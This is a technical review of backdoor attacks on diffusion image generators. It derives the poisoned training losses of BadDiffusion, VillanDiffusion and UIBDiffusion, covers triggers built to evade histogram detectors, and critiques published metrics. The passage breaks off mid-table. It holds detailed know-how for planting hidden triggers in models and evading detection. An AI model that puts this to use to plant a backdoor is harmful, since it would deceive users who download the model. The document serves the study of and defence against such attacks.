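# Image-agnostic backdoor triggers in diffusion models

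## Diffusion models and backdoors

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates an image by starting with an array of random numbers, called noise, and removing a little of the noise at a time until a picture remains. In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) showed that whoever trains such a model can hide a second behaviour in it, using a method they named BadDiffusion. One of their models produces a new face each time from ordinary starting noise, as an untampered model would. When the researchers add a picture of eyeglasses to the noise, the model produces the same picture of a cat, whichever noise they start from.

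The hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. The attacker plants it during training, and it appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger (the eyeglasses). The picture the attacker wants (the cat) is the target image. The eyeglasses are an image-agnostic trigger because the same fixed pattern works on any input. They are also easy to see, and later researchers have tried to replace such triggers with patterns too faint to notice. Their measurements of how well this works conflict.

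### How a clean model works

Training starts from a procedure that destroys images, the forward process. Take a training image x_0 as an array of pixel values. At each of T steps (often about a thousand) the forward process shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise:

x_t = √α_t·x_{t−1} + √(1−α_t)·ε

The number α_t lies between 0 and 1, and ε is an array of independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Two steps in a row leave √(α_1·α_2)·x_0 plus noise of variance α_2·(1−α_1) + (1−α_2), which simplifies to 1−α_1·α_2. The pattern continues for any number of steps. Writing ᾱ_t for the product of all the α's up to step t, one can therefore jump straight from the clean image to step t:

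x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

For example, when ᾱ_t is 0.64, the noisy image is 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise. By the last step, ᾱ_t is close to zero and almost none of the image remains. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (DDPM, 2020) uses this design.

The network, ε_θ, learns to undo the damage. For each training example the procedure picks an image, a step t and some noise ε at random, mixes them by the formula above, and gives the network only the mixture x_t and the step number. The network outputs its estimate of the noise, and the loss is the average squared error:

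L = E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

*Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) derives the squared-error loss on the noise estimate from the usual aim of making the training images probable under the model. A lower bound on that probability splits into one term per step, and each term compares the true Gaussian distribution of the slightly cleaner image with the network's Gaussian approximation of it. The two distributions have the same variance, so only their means matter, and these differ only because one uses the true noise and the other uses the network's estimate. The derivation leaves a weight that depends on t in front of the squared error, which the DDPM researchers dropped because they got better images without it.

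An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean image, since one can solve the mixing formula for x_0. *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) makes the equivalence explicit: each generation step amounts to predicting the clean image and then drawing a slightly less noisy image that fits the prediction. Early predictions are poor. Squared error favours the average of all the images that could lie behind the noise, and an average of many faces is a blur. This is why generation takes many small steps. It draws x_T from a standard Gaussian and then, for t from T down to 1, computes

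x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t)·(x_t − ((1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t))·ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t·z

where z is fresh noise (zero at the last step) and σ_t sets its strength.

The loss constrains the network only on inputs that the forward process produces. Adding a strong image of eyeglasses to the starting noise shifts the noise's mean from zero to that image, and clean training almost never covers such inputs. An attacker can therefore choose what the model does with them while leaving the rest of its behaviour roughly unchanged. BadDiffusion does this by altering the forward process for the poisoned examples during training. At generation time, only the mean of the starting noise changes, and the procedure stays the same.

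### Model families and samplers

DDPM fades the image out as the noise grows, whereas noise conditional score networks (NCSN) keep the image at full strength and add noise until it hides the image. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) treats the two as one family with different schedules for content and noise. An NCSN learns the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density and points from a noisy image towards more probable ones. DDPM's network estimates the noise, which gives the score up to a scale factor, because for Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the score of a noisy image given its clean original is −ε/σ, where ε is the noise scaled to unit variance.

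Latent diffusion models run the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image. They use an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the encoder compresses the image into a smaller array and the decoder turns the diffusion output back into pixels. *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) treats a latent model as a DDPM in the autoencoder's latent space and adds the trigger to the starting noise there. Stable Diffusion, a well-known latent model, also takes a text prompt. Attackers can hide triggers in prompts too, but that is a different attack from changing the noise.

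The procedure that turns starting noise into an image with a trained network is the sampler. In continuous time, generation follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)²·∇log q(x)]·dt + g(t)·dw̄

The functions f and g come from the forward process, ∇log q is the score, which the network supplies, and dw̄ stands for fresh randomness at every moment. An ordinary differential equation (ODE) does the same job without the randomness:

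dx = [f(x, t) − ½·g(t)²·∇log q(x)]·dt

The two equations yield the same distribution of images at every moment, although the individual paths differ. The DDPM step given above is an SDE sampler. DPM-Solver and DDIM (with its usual setting of σ_t = 0) are ODE samplers, so the starting noise determines the image. DDIM can also skip steps, and skipping every second step makes it about twice as fast.

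A user can switch samplers without retraining the model, so an attacker cannot know which sampler the backdoor will have to work with. VillanDiffusion (Chou et al.) attributes BadDiffusion's trouble with ODE samplers to the factor ½.

### From a wrong label to a chosen picture

Researchers studied backdoors in image classifiers before they studied them in diffusion models. For example, an attacker might paste a small yellow square onto some photographs of stop signs in a training set and relabel them as speed-limit signs. A classifier trained on this set learns to recognize ordinary signs correctly but classifies stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on clean test photographs stays high, so the usual test does not expose the backdoor. An adversarial perturbation, which people sometimes confuse with a backdoor, is a small change to the input that an attacker computes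 to make an unaltered model err.

A generator has no label for the attacker to swap. If the attacker only added cat pictures to a training set of faces, the model would probably just draw a cat now and then, since nothing would tie the cats to the trigger. In VillanDiffusion, Chou and colleagues argue that traditional data poisoning does not work because a diffusion model learns the score function of a distribution, not the distribution itself. The attacker has to change both the poisoned examples and what the network learns to predict for them.

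The inputs also differ, since a classifier receives a photograph and an image generator of this kind receives noise. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *UIBDiffusion*, cite this as the reason defences designed for classifiers fail against backdoors in diffusion models. The backdoored generator also has a harder task, because it has to reproduce every pixel of a particular picture, sometimes after a thousand denoising steps, while a classifier only has to output one wrong label. An attack can therefore partly succeed, by producing a smeared version of the target picture or by producing the picture from only some of the starting noises.

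### Who attacks whom

In the usual threat model, an attacker publishes a tampered model on a site such as Hugging Face, where developers share trained networks, and a user downloads it. Such downloads are common because training from scratch is expensive, and many public models are themselves modified copies of other public models. BadDiffusion (Chou et al.) gives the example of Waifu Diffusion, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion. The paper assumes that the user checks the quality of the images against the training data and accepts the model if the score is as good as advertised. The attacker therefore wants the model to produce normal images without the trigger (which the papers call high utility) and the target image with it (high specificity).

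In this threat model, the attacker controls all of the training, including the data and the loss. Later papers mostly assume a more capable user. Han and colleagues argue that their faint trigger would survive even if the user could inspect the whole poisoned training set and run any defence before deployment. Truong and Le assume that defenders will test the downloaded model for backdoors, and they add malicious insiders and third-party fine-tuning services to the list of possible attackers.

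Truong and Le's argument for a low poison rate fits poorly with their threat model. They say a low rate makes the attack more realistic because attackers can usually poison only a small fraction of the training data. But their attacker fine-tunes the model himself and uses an altered forward process, so his access to the data is not limited. A low poison rate may still help him by doing less damage to the ordinary images, but it alone would not let an outsider carry out the attack by uploading a few poisoned images to the web.

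To activate the backdoor, someone must add the trigger to the starting noise, because the software that normally generates this noise will not produce a trigger such as a pair of eyeglasses by chance. The trigger can also be added to an image that the user gives the model to repair, since the same backdoors work when a diffusion model fills in missing parts of a picture. Truong and colleagues describe another route, in which the attacker publishes the trigger so that anyone can use a reputable organisation's model to generate violent or otherwise damaging pictures. This harms the organisation's reputation more than it harms the person using the model.

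### The datasets and the measures

Most of the experiments use two image collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which are 32×32-pixel colour photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals. CelebA-HQ contains photographs of celebrities' faces, which these studies use at 256×256 pixels or smaller. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers and a 256×256 CelebA-HQ image of 196,608, so an attack on CelebA-HQ must produce far more values correctly. CIFAR-10 has received most of the attention because experiments on it take less compute. In BadDiffusion, for example, Chou and colleagues averaged most CIFAR-10 results over three runs but did not repeat the CelebA-HQ ones.

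The poison rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the target image. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 10% means 5,000 images and a rate of 0.2% means 100. The rate doesn't account for the length of training, and therefore how many times the network is trained on each poisoned example, so two attacks at the same rate can involve very different amounts of training.

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference, pixel by pixel, between a triggered generation and the target image; lower means a closer match. An MSE means little without a baseline, the error of an untampered model against the same target. When Chou and colleagues gave triggered noise to an untampered CIFAR-10 model, the error was 0.106 against a pattern called Corner, 0.241 against a hat and 0.338 against a shoe. An error of 0.1 is therefore a complete failure for Corner but a partial success for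 the shoe. The mean also doesn't show how the errors are spread. If nine generations in ten are perfect and the tenth has an error of 0.24 against the hat, the mean is 0.024, the same as if every generation had an error of 0.024.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small patches of the two pictures, and reaches 1 when they are identical. It reflects human judgements of resemblance better than MSE does, but large flat areas can inflate it. Truong and Le found both measures misleading for some failed attacks, which produced black images with stray artefacts yet had abnormally low MSE and high SSIM. This was probably because the target had large dark areas, which a black image already matches. Truong and Le removed these values from their tables.

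Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered generations that match the target image. It is easy to understand but perhaps the hardest metric to compare between papers, since a difference may come only from how each paper defines a match. In VillanDiffusion, Chou and colleagues count a generation as a success if its MSE falls below a threshold. A loose threshold would count some of the black squares as matches, and a strict one would reject a cat with slightly wrong colours. Han and colleagues define ASR as the percentage of target images among triggered generations, without giving a threshold.

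Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures the quality of the ordinary images. A pretrained network converts the real and the generated pictures into lists of features, and the FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the two sets:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2·(Σ_r·Σ_g)^½)

A lower FID is better. The score also depends on the sampler. In the BadDiffusion experiments, an untampered CIFAR-10 model has an FID of 14.83 with DDPM's own sampler, 16.3 with DDIM and 13.0 with DPM-Solver. Because FID compares whole collections of images, a rare fault hardly changes it. If a backdoored model produced the target cat image once in a thousand ordinary generations, there would be about ten cats among the 10,000 images that Chou and colleagues sampled, too few to shift the mean by much.

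The user in the threat model relies on FID to decide whether to trust a download, but FID cannot reveal the backdoor because the researchers compute it on images made without the trigger. The backdoored model can even have a better (lower) FID than the clean one. In Chou and colleagues' experiment, the clean face generator had an FID of 8.43, and the version with the eyeglasses backdoor had 7.43 at a poison rate of 20%. On CIFAR-10 the gap was wider, with an FID of 14.83 for the clean model and between 7.4 and 11.0 for the backdoored models at a poison rate of 10%.

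The poisoned model probably improved because of the extra training rather than the poisoning, since the attacker continues to train it on mostly clean images from the same dataset. Comparing it with a clean model given the same extra training would settle the question. Chou and colleagues trained such a model on CIFAR-10, but they report its FID as 28.59 and describe that as better than 14.83. Lower FID is better, so either the number or the description must be wrong.

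## How a fixed trigger is planted, and why it works with many samplers

BadDiffusion trains one network to reverse two forward processes. In the first, clean images fade into plain noise, as in any DDPM. In the second, used for poisoned examples, the target image fades into noise that contains the trigger. The starting noise determines which process the trained network reverses.

### The poisoned forward process

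Let y be the target image (the cat) and r the poisoned image, an ordinary training photograph with the trigger pasted on, such as a face that now wears the attacker's eyeglasses. Chou and colleagues make the noisy versions of a poisoned example with the formula

x′_t = √ᾱ_t·y + (1−√ᾱ_t)·r + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

Without the middle term, this is the clean formula with y as the image. The middle term gives r more weight as y's weight falls toward 0, and the two weights always add up to 1. The noise is as strong as in the clean process.

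For example, a pixel might have a value of 0.8 in the target and 0.5 in the poisoned image. When ᾱ_t is 0.25, its square root is 0.5, so the mean of the noisy pixel is 0.5·0.8 + 0.5·0.5 = 0.65 and its variance is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The table shows the pixel from the start of the process almost to the end.

| ᾱ_t | Weight of y | Weight of r | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
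| 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.503 | 0.9999 |

At the last step, the mean is effectively r and the variance is 1. A clean training image ends in noise with the same variance but a mean of zero.

A single step of the poisoned process is

x′_t = √α_t·x′_{t−1} + (1−√α_t)·r + √(1−α_t)·ε

Subtracting r from both sides gives

x′_t − r = √α_t·(x′_{t−1} − r) + √(1−α_t)·ε

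which is the ordinary DDPM step for the quantity x′ − r. The poisoned process is therefore ordinary diffusion with its centre moved from zero to r, run on a dataset that contains one picture.

This is why the trigger can lead to the same picture from any starting noise. A poisoned array can only have come from the cat, whereas the same ordinary noise could have come from many faces. Suppose the pixel above comes out at 1.516 when ᾱ_t is 0.25. Given y and r, the noise must have been (1.516 − 0.65)/0.866 = 1.

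The network doesn't receive r as a separate input, so it has to recognise the trigger inside the noisy array. A single pixel is weak evidence because ordinary noise also often produces values around 1.5, so the network has to combine the evidence from all the trigger's pixels.

The derivation in the BadDiffusion paper contains a second version of the formula, in which r has the weight √(1−ᾱ_t) instead of 1−√ᾱ_t. This would make the example pixel's mean 0.83 instead of 0.65. Only 1−√ᾱ_t agrees with the one-step formula, so the other weight is probably a misprint.

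### The two-part loss

The user's sampler has no term for r. At each step it subtracts a multiple of the network's output from the array, then divides by √α_t to undo the shrinking of the forward process. The division also enlarges r slightly, when r should be fading out. To reverse the poisoned process, each step would also have to subtract (1−√α_t)·r before dividing.

The attacker cannot count on changing the sampler, so he puts the extra subtraction into the network's output. For a poisoned example, the network has to predict the noise plus a certain dose of r:

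ε + k_t·r, where k_t = (1−√α_t)·√(1−ᾱ_t)/(1−α_t)

The sampler multiplies this output by (1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t), which turns the second part, k_t·r, into exactly (1−√α_t)·r. Because 1−α_t equals (1−√α_t)·(1+√α_t), k_t simplifies to √(1−ᾱ_t)/(1+√α_t). The steps are small, so α_t is close to 1 and k_t is close to ½·√(1−ᾱ_t). For the example pixel, k_t is about 0.43, and the correct output for a noise value of 1 is about 1.22.

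The loss then has two parts:

for a clean example, L = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

for a poisoned example, L = ‖ε + k_t·r − ε_θ(x′_t, t)‖²

The clean part of the training objective is the usual DDPM loss, which preserves the quality of ordinary images. The poisoned part trains the model to produce the target when the trigger is present, and the poison rate sets the balance between the two parts. VillanDiffusion (Chou et al.) expresses the same objective as a weighted sum. Each training image has a weight of 0 or 1 for each part, so one image can count towards both.

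An attacker can plant the trigger by fine-tuning a finished clean model. On CIFAR-10, Chou and colleagues found that fine-tuning gave a consistently lower FID than training from scratch with the same loss, and a comparable error on the target image.

### Patches, whole pictures and added patterns

The loss treats r as an array of numbers and does not depend on how the attacker made it. BadDiffusion makes it by replacement:

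r = M⊙g + (1−M)⊙x

Here x is the clean photograph, g is the trigger, and M is a mask with ones where the trigger goes and zeros elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The trigger replaces the photograph's pixels where the mask is one and leaves the rest unchanged, so a stop-sign trigger has the same pixels in every poisoned example.

TrojDiff, an attack that Weixin Chen, Dawn Song and Bo Li presented in 2023, can use a whole picture as the trigger. Han and colleagues give Hello Kitty as an example. Such a trigger shifts values throughout the starting noise, whereas a stop sign shifts only a patch, but a person can easily recognise both.

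TrojDiff and BadDiffusion also differ in what the attacker has to control. VillanDiffusion (Chou et al.) describes TrojDiff as assuming that the attacker can alter both the training and the sampler, and as applying correction terms to DDPM and DDIM. BadDiffusion does not need access to the sampler, which an attacker who only uploads a model does not have.

UIBDiffusion adds its trigger to the photograph instead of overwriting part of it:

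r = x + s·τ

The pattern τ comes from a generator network trained to fool an image classifier, and s sets its strength. (Han and colleagues write the strength as ε, which we use for the noise.) If a pixel in the photograph has the value −0.3 and s·τ is 0.04 there, the pixel becomes −0.26. A masked trigger with the value 0.5 would set the pixel to 0.5, whatever the photograph contained.

Adding the trigger to the photograph allows the trigger to be faint, since the photograph remains visible everywhere. It also makes the trigger harder to isolate, because every pixel still varies from photograph to photograph and only the small shift is constant. A stop sign, by contrast, gives some pixels the same value in all the poisoned examples.

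### The photograph that is missing at generation

In both forms, r contains a photograph, so the poisoned process ends in noise whose mean is a photograph with a trigger on it. The network receives this noise in the noisiest poisoned examples. At generation, there is no photograph. Chou and colleagues' sampling procedure for BadDiffusion starts from noise with mean g, the trigger alone. Han and colleagues also describe their triggered input as sampled noise with the trigger stamped on it.

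For a masked trigger, the mismatch between training and generation affects only part of the array. The starting noise has the same mean as in training under the eyeglasses, but outside them it lacks the face that was present in training. For an additive trigger, the mismatch covers every pixel, and the missing photograph is much stronger than the remaining pattern.

In VillanDiffusion, Chou and colleagues address this problem for score-based models (NCSN) by adding training examples in which the bare trigger g replaces r, so that the network learns to respond even without a photograph in the background. When these extra examples amounted to 70% of the size of the dataset, the attack succeeded about 70% of the time and the FID rose by 12.7%. The DDPM training procedures published in both of their papers use r throughout, as does the procedure for UIBDiffusion.

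The DDPM attacks apparently work anyway, so the network carries over what it learned from triggered photographs to triggered noise. This is plausible for a stop sign, since the part of the array that matters is the same in both, but more surprising for UIBDiffusion. Near the last step, a poisoned training array contains all of its photograph while a clean one contains almost nothing of its own, so the network could in principle learn to tell them apart by the photograph and ignore τ.

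If the model had learned only that, noise plus τ would produce ordinary images. Han and colleagues report that noise plus τ produces the target, so if their tests started from noise as they describe, τ must have an effect of its own. Adding a photograph without τ to the starting noise would show whether the photograph can also activate the backdoor.

There is some evidence that photographs without the trigger don't activate a backdoor that uses a visible one. VillanDiffusion tested models with a stop-sign backdoor by having them repair damaged CIFAR-10 photographs. It compared the repaired photographs with the originals using LPIPS, a distance between images based on a neural network's features. For photographs with lines missing, the distance was 0.28 at a poison rate of 20%, against 0.32 for an untampered model. A model that turned every photograph into the target would presumably have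 done much worse. However, repairing a photograph is a different task from generating an image from almost pure noise, so the result doesn't establish whether the same is true of generation.

### Why BadDiffusion fails with ODE samplers

The amount k_t·r is correct only for a sampler that uses the network's full output. SDE samplers do, but the ODE halves the score term.

SDE and ODE samplers are both correct for an untampered network. An SDE sampler adds fresh noise at every step, which spreads the arrays out, and half of the score's pull counters that spread. An ODE sampler adds no noise, so it needs only half the pull.

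Fresh noise does not offset the dose of r, which is a fixed displacement that the attacker has added to the network's output. An ODE sampler uses the whole output at half strength, so it subtracts only half as much of r as the poisoned process requires. The other half stays in the array, and each later division by √α_t enlarges it. After enough steps, the array is probably unlike anything in the training examples, and the network's predictions no longer lead to the cat.

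One can check this by hand with DDIM, whose deterministic step is simple. For the array to stay on the poisoned path, the network would have to output about ε + √(1−ᾱ_t)·r. The term added to ε is twice the one BadDiffusion trains the network to add. For the example pixel, the network should add about 0.43 to the noise value, but BadDiffusion trains it to add about 0.22.

In VillanDiffusion, Chou and colleagues trained a BadDiffusion model with a stop sign as the trigger, a hat as the target and a poison rate of 20%. The trigger did almost nothing with the ODE samplers UniPC, DPM-Solver, DDIM and PNDM. The MSE was 0.235 or 0.236, compared with 0.241 for an untampered model.

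Raising the poison rate to 50% lowered the error by only about 0.001. More poisoned examples cannot help if each one trains the model on the wrong dose for the sampler.

### How VillanDiffusion repairs it

VillanDiffusion starts from a more general version of the poisoned process, so that it covers other model families as well as DDPM:

x′_t = α̂(t)·y + ρ̂(t)·r + β̂(t)·ε

The functions α̂ and β̂ are the model's own schedules for content and noise. The function ρ̂, which Chou and colleagues call the correction term, brings in the poisoned image; it starts near 0 and ends near 1. For DDPM, setting ρ̂(t) to 1−√ᾱ_t gives the BadDiffusion process.

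The researchers then derive the reverse process and write it as a differential equation with an adjustable amount of randomness, ζ. At ζ = 1 the equation is an SDE, and at ζ = 0 it is an ODE. The network's output enters with the factor (1+ζ)/2, which is 1 for the SDE and ½ for the ODE. To cancel this factor, the dose of r has to contain its inverse. For a poisoned example, the loss becomes

L = ‖ε − [2H(t)/((1+ζ)·G(t)²)]·r − ε_θ(x′_t, t)‖²

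where H and G follow from the three schedules. In a DDPM, H(t)/G(t)² works out to −k_t, so the network has to predict

ε + [2/(1+ζ)]·k_t·r

At ζ = 1, this is BadDiffusion's loss. At ζ = 0, one coefficient in the training target doubles, as the DDIM calculation requires. The fix changes only that coefficient, not the trigger, the target image or the sampler.

Chou and colleagues tested the explanation by varying the randomness of a single sampler. DDIM has a setting, η, that scales the fresh noise added at each step. At η = 0 the sampler is deterministic, and at η = 1 it adds as much noise as DDPM's own sampler. The variance of the noise grows with η², so ζ corresponds to η² when the steps are small. The second column of the table gives the dose needed at each setting, calculated from this relation as a multiple of BadDiffusion's dose. The other columns give the measured MSE for the stop sign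 and the hat at a poison rate of 20%.

| DDIM η | Dose required | MSE, BadDiffusion (dose 1) | MSE, VillanDiffusion with ζ = 0 (dose 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.236 | 0.00004 |
| 0.2 | 1.92 | 0.236 | 0.000004 |
| 0.4 | 1.72 | 0.237 | 0.0026 |
| 0.6 | 1.47 | 0.239 | 0.087 |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 0.240 | 0.179 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.019 | 0.146 |

Each model's backdoor works when its dose matches the sampler. The main text of VillanDiffusion reverses the BadDiffusion result, reporting success at η = 0 and failure at η = 1. The measurements and the appendix show the opposite, as the theory predicts.

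The ζ = 0 model tolerates a moderate mismatch. At η = 0.4 its dose is 16% too large, and the hat still comes out well. BadDiffusion's model fails even at η = 0.8, where its dose is only 18% too small. A shortfall seems to do more damage than a surplus, but this evidence comes from only two models and one sampler, so the difference could have other causes.

The UIBDiffusion paper compares BadDiffusion, VillanDiffusion and UIBDiffusion on DDPM, with the last two trained in the SDE setting. By the same calculation, the VillanDiffusion loss in that setting is identical to the BadDiffusion loss. The comparison is therefore a test of triggers, and any gap between BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion must come from something other than the repair for ODE samplers.

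Score-based models fit the framework less well. An NCSN never fades the target out, and ρ̂ ends near 1. At the last step, the poisoned image is therefore about as strong as the target, and noise that hides one will largely hide the other. This may be partly why these models are hard to backdoor. On an NCSN, Han and colleagues reached an ASR of 82% only when they poisoned 98% of the training examples.

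### The test on eleven samplers

UIBDiffusion uses the VillanDiffusion loss, including ζ, and changes only how the trigger is added to the photograph. The factor 2/(1+ζ) does not depend on what the trigger looks like. Chou and colleagues had already used this loss in VillanDiffusion to make stop-sign and grey-box triggers work with ten ODE samplers. UIBDiffusion therefore works with many samplers because of the training loss, and an adversarial pattern is not necessary for this.

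Han and colleagues tested their trigger on a CIFAR-10 DDPM with eleven samplers (ten, according to another passage in their paper) and report an ASR of 100% with all of them. These are probably the samplers used in the VillanDiffusion experiments: DDPM's own SDE sampler, DDIM, UniPC, DEIS, PNDM, Heun, LMSD and four versions of DPM-Solver.

VillanDiffusion reports results for eleven samplers, but these may amount to fewer than eleven separate tests because some of the results are identical. With the stop sign trigger and the Corner target, UniPC, DEIS and the four versions of DPM-Solver have the same FID, MSE and SSIM at every poison rate. PNDM, Heun and LMSD also match one another. For other targets, a few of the values differ slightly.

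All these samplers solve the same equation, so they should produce similar images from the same starting noise. But they approximate it in different ways, so I would not expect three measures to match across samplers to the last printed digit. Perhaps the software ran the same sampler under several names. UIBDiffusion builds on the VillanDiffusion framework, so its test could have the same problem.

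The paper does not state how many models produced the eleven results. It describes training for SDE samplers and training for ODE samplers separately, which suggests at least two. The loss also suggests more than one model, because the attacker has to set ζ before training starts. In the DDIM experiment above, the model trained with ζ = 0 failed once the sampler became fully random, with an MSE of 0.146.

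Training one model on both values of ζ would not solve this. The network's inputs, the noisy array and the step number, do not identify the sampler, so it cannot give one output for an SDE sampler and another for an ODE sampler. Training with squared error would push its output towards the average of the two doses, which is 1.5 times BadDiffusion's dose and wrong for both samplers.

VillanDiffusion also combines results from different models, taking the figures for DDPM's sampler from the BadDiffusion experiments and training new models for the ODE samplers. So when Han and colleagues describe a single trigger that works with different samplers, this is best read as meaning that the same pattern τ can be used in several training runs. Each resulting model has a backdoor for only one type of sampler. An attacker who expects users to prefer fast samplers would probably choose ζ = 0.

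The 100% figure also depends on the poison rate. In the appendix, Han and colleagues report a high success rate at a poison rate of 5% with DDPM's sampler, but DDIM needed 10%. To reach 100% early in training, they needed 30% with DDPM's sampler and 70% with DDIM. These results are compatible with the 100% figure if the main test used enough poisoned examples for every sampler.

Visible triggers show a similar lag. With the stop sign trigger and the hat target at a poison rate of 10%, Chou and colleagues report an MSE of 0.031 for DDIM and 0.004 for DDPM's sampler. At 20%, both are below 0.001. The ODE version may be harder to learn because the network has to add twice as much of r to its output. An ODE sampler also adds no fresh noise that could reduce an early error, so a slightly wrong first step can affect the whole image.

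## What image-agnostic means when the input is noise

Han and colleagues call their trigger universal because one pattern works on "any images and all diffusion models with different samplers". They also test it with several target images. These are four separate claims, about inputs, models, samplers and targets, and a pattern could satisfy one and fail the others.

### One pattern for every input

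The term "image-agnostic" means only that the trigger works on every input. In unconditional generation, where the model receives no prompt or picture, that means nearly every array of starting noise. Researchers can test this by adding the same trigger pattern to many new arrays and counting how often the target appears. Even if 100 out of 100 attempts succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%, but after 10,000 successes with no failures, it is probably below 0.03%.

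The same arrays also have to go through the model without the pattern, because otherwise a model that always draws the cat would pass the test. *Gungnir* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of this in an attack on models that turn one picture into another. An early version of the training made the model produce the target whatever picture it received.

Requiring a fixed pattern restricts the attacker. If the trigger could depend on the noise ε and be of any size, the attacker could add c − ε for some fixed array c. The sum would always be c, so the model would have to learn only one input. A fixed pattern leaves the randomness in place, so the network has to detect the pattern under different noise each time.

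Gaussian noise arrays are all statistically alike, so a pattern that works on a thousand of them will probably work on the next one. Photographs vary more, so it is less certain that a pattern that works on a thousand photographs of beaches will also work on a photograph of a crowd.

### Samplers, models and targets

Researchers can test whether a backdoor works with every sampler by training one model and changing the sampler without retraining. The result depends on the training loss, not the pattern (see the previous section).

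In research on classifiers, "model-agnostic" usually means that a perturbation computed for one network also fools networks the attacker never touched. A backdoor trigger can't do this, because a model connects the pattern with the target only if someone has trained it to. When Han and colleagues gave triggered noise to untampered models, the attack success rate was 0%. An untampered NCSN produced ordinary images. In their other tests, the untampered model produced black images, which is odd for such a faint pattern.

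A trigger can be "model-agnostic" only in the sense that an attacker can plant the same pattern in many models by training each of them. The evidence for this is mixed. Han and colleagues' trigger works well on a DDPM, but on an NCSN the ASR was only 12% at a poison rate of 50% and 34% at 90%. At 98%, the one rate where the attack mostly succeeded, the FID was 73.3, compared with 24.2 without poisoning. The pattern may not be the cause, since visible triggers also work poorly on NCSNs. Planting a stop sign in the same NCSN at the same poison rates would help settle this.

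The NCSN used the same network architecture as the DDPM, so the experiment varied the diffusion process rather than the architecture. The evidence on latent models is unclear because the main text of the UIBDiffusion paper lists a latent model for the face experiments, while the appendix describes the face model as a DDPM. The researchers also made separate triggers for CIFAR-10 and CelebA-HQ. A CIFAR-10 pattern is too small for a CelebA-HQ array unless it is enlarged.

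A trigger that leads to one fixed target picture cannot also lead to another in the same model, because nothing else in the input would determine which one the model produces. Universality over targets therefore means that an attacker can reuse the pattern in a new training run with a different picture. Han and colleagues do not use the target when they make their pattern, so it is not tailored to any particular picture. On CIFAR-10, both the hat and the shoe reached an ASR of 100% at a poison rate of 5%, and the researchers also show results for a cat. Three pictures are a small sample, and a picture that failed under the same conditions would refute the claim.

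TooBad is a counterexample, because Truong and Le choose the target first and then adjust the trigger until an untampered model's output resembles that target. The resulting pattern is fixed and works on any noise, so it is image-agnostic, but it is specific to one target. An attacker could still use it to plant a backdoor with a different target, as with any pattern, but would probably lose the benefit of the optimisation. The pattern may also suit some models better than others, because Truong and Le compute it with either the victim model or another diffusion model.

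### Fixed patterns that are not faint

Visible triggers such as a grey box or a stop sign are also fully image-agnostic, so this property does not distinguish UAP-based triggers from them. UAP-based triggers differ in that they are faint and come from a method for fooling classifiers. Neither property implies the other, since someone could draw a faint pattern at random or scale up a universal perturbation until it was visible.

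A trigger can also be inconspicuous without being small. Sui, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *DisDet*, blend the trigger δ with the noise:

x_T = (1−γ)·δ + γ·ε

The number γ lies between 0 and 1. The researchers first hold the diffusion model fixed and adjust δ until a histogram of the blended values resembles one of ordinary noise. They then train the model to respond to that δ. Nearly all the blended arrays passed a histogram-based detector that had caught every earlier trigger the researchers tried.

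If γ is 0.8, the noise supplies a variance of 0.64, so the trigger has to supply the other 0.36 to match the variance of 1 in ordinary noise. It therefore typically shifts a value by about 0.6, which is large for noise with a standard deviation of 1. The trigger passes the histogram test because its own values are spread out like noise. But a histogram ignores where each value sits in the array, so a person might still see the trigger.

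### A learned trigger for noise

Li, Ma and Cheng (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, use a component they call a trigger generator. For unconditional generation it returns the same pattern δ for every noise array, so the trigger is image-agnostic. They learn the pattern and the backdoored model together through two nested optimisations. The inner one holds the model fixed and looks for the δ that minimises

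‖S(ε + δ) − y‖², with no entry of δ larger than C in absolute value

Here S is a complete sampling run, y is the target image and C is the size limit. The outer optimisation holds δ fixed and trains the model on clean and poisoned examples. The inner optimisation takes a lot of computation because it has to trace the effect of δ through every denoising step, so the researchers use a shortened DDIM run.

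Their poisoned examples follow the BadDiffusion formula, but with the trigger δ alone in place of the poisoned photograph r. Unlike in UIBDiffusion, the noisiest training examples therefore match the noise from which generation starts. The network cannot have learned to respond to a photograph, so any success of the attack must come from δ.

The network has to predict ε + ζ_t·δ, where ζ_t is a coefficient that Li and colleagues derive from DDIM (unrelated to the ζ in VillanDiffusion). When the steps are small, ζ_t is close to √(1−ᾱ_t), which is the amount of δ an ODE sampler needs. They test only DDIM and DPM-Solver, both ODE samplers, though they describe their loss as suitable for a wide range of samplers. DDPM's own sampler needs half as much δ, so the same model would probably fail with it.

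The table gives their results for triggers in the starting noise. The poison rate was 5% for the single fixed trigger on CIFAR-10 and 30% for the one on CelebA-HQ, and C was 0.2 for both.

| Trigger | Dataset | FID, clean model | FID, backdoored model | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed pattern | CIFAR-10 | 12.80 | 11.76 | 0.0031 |
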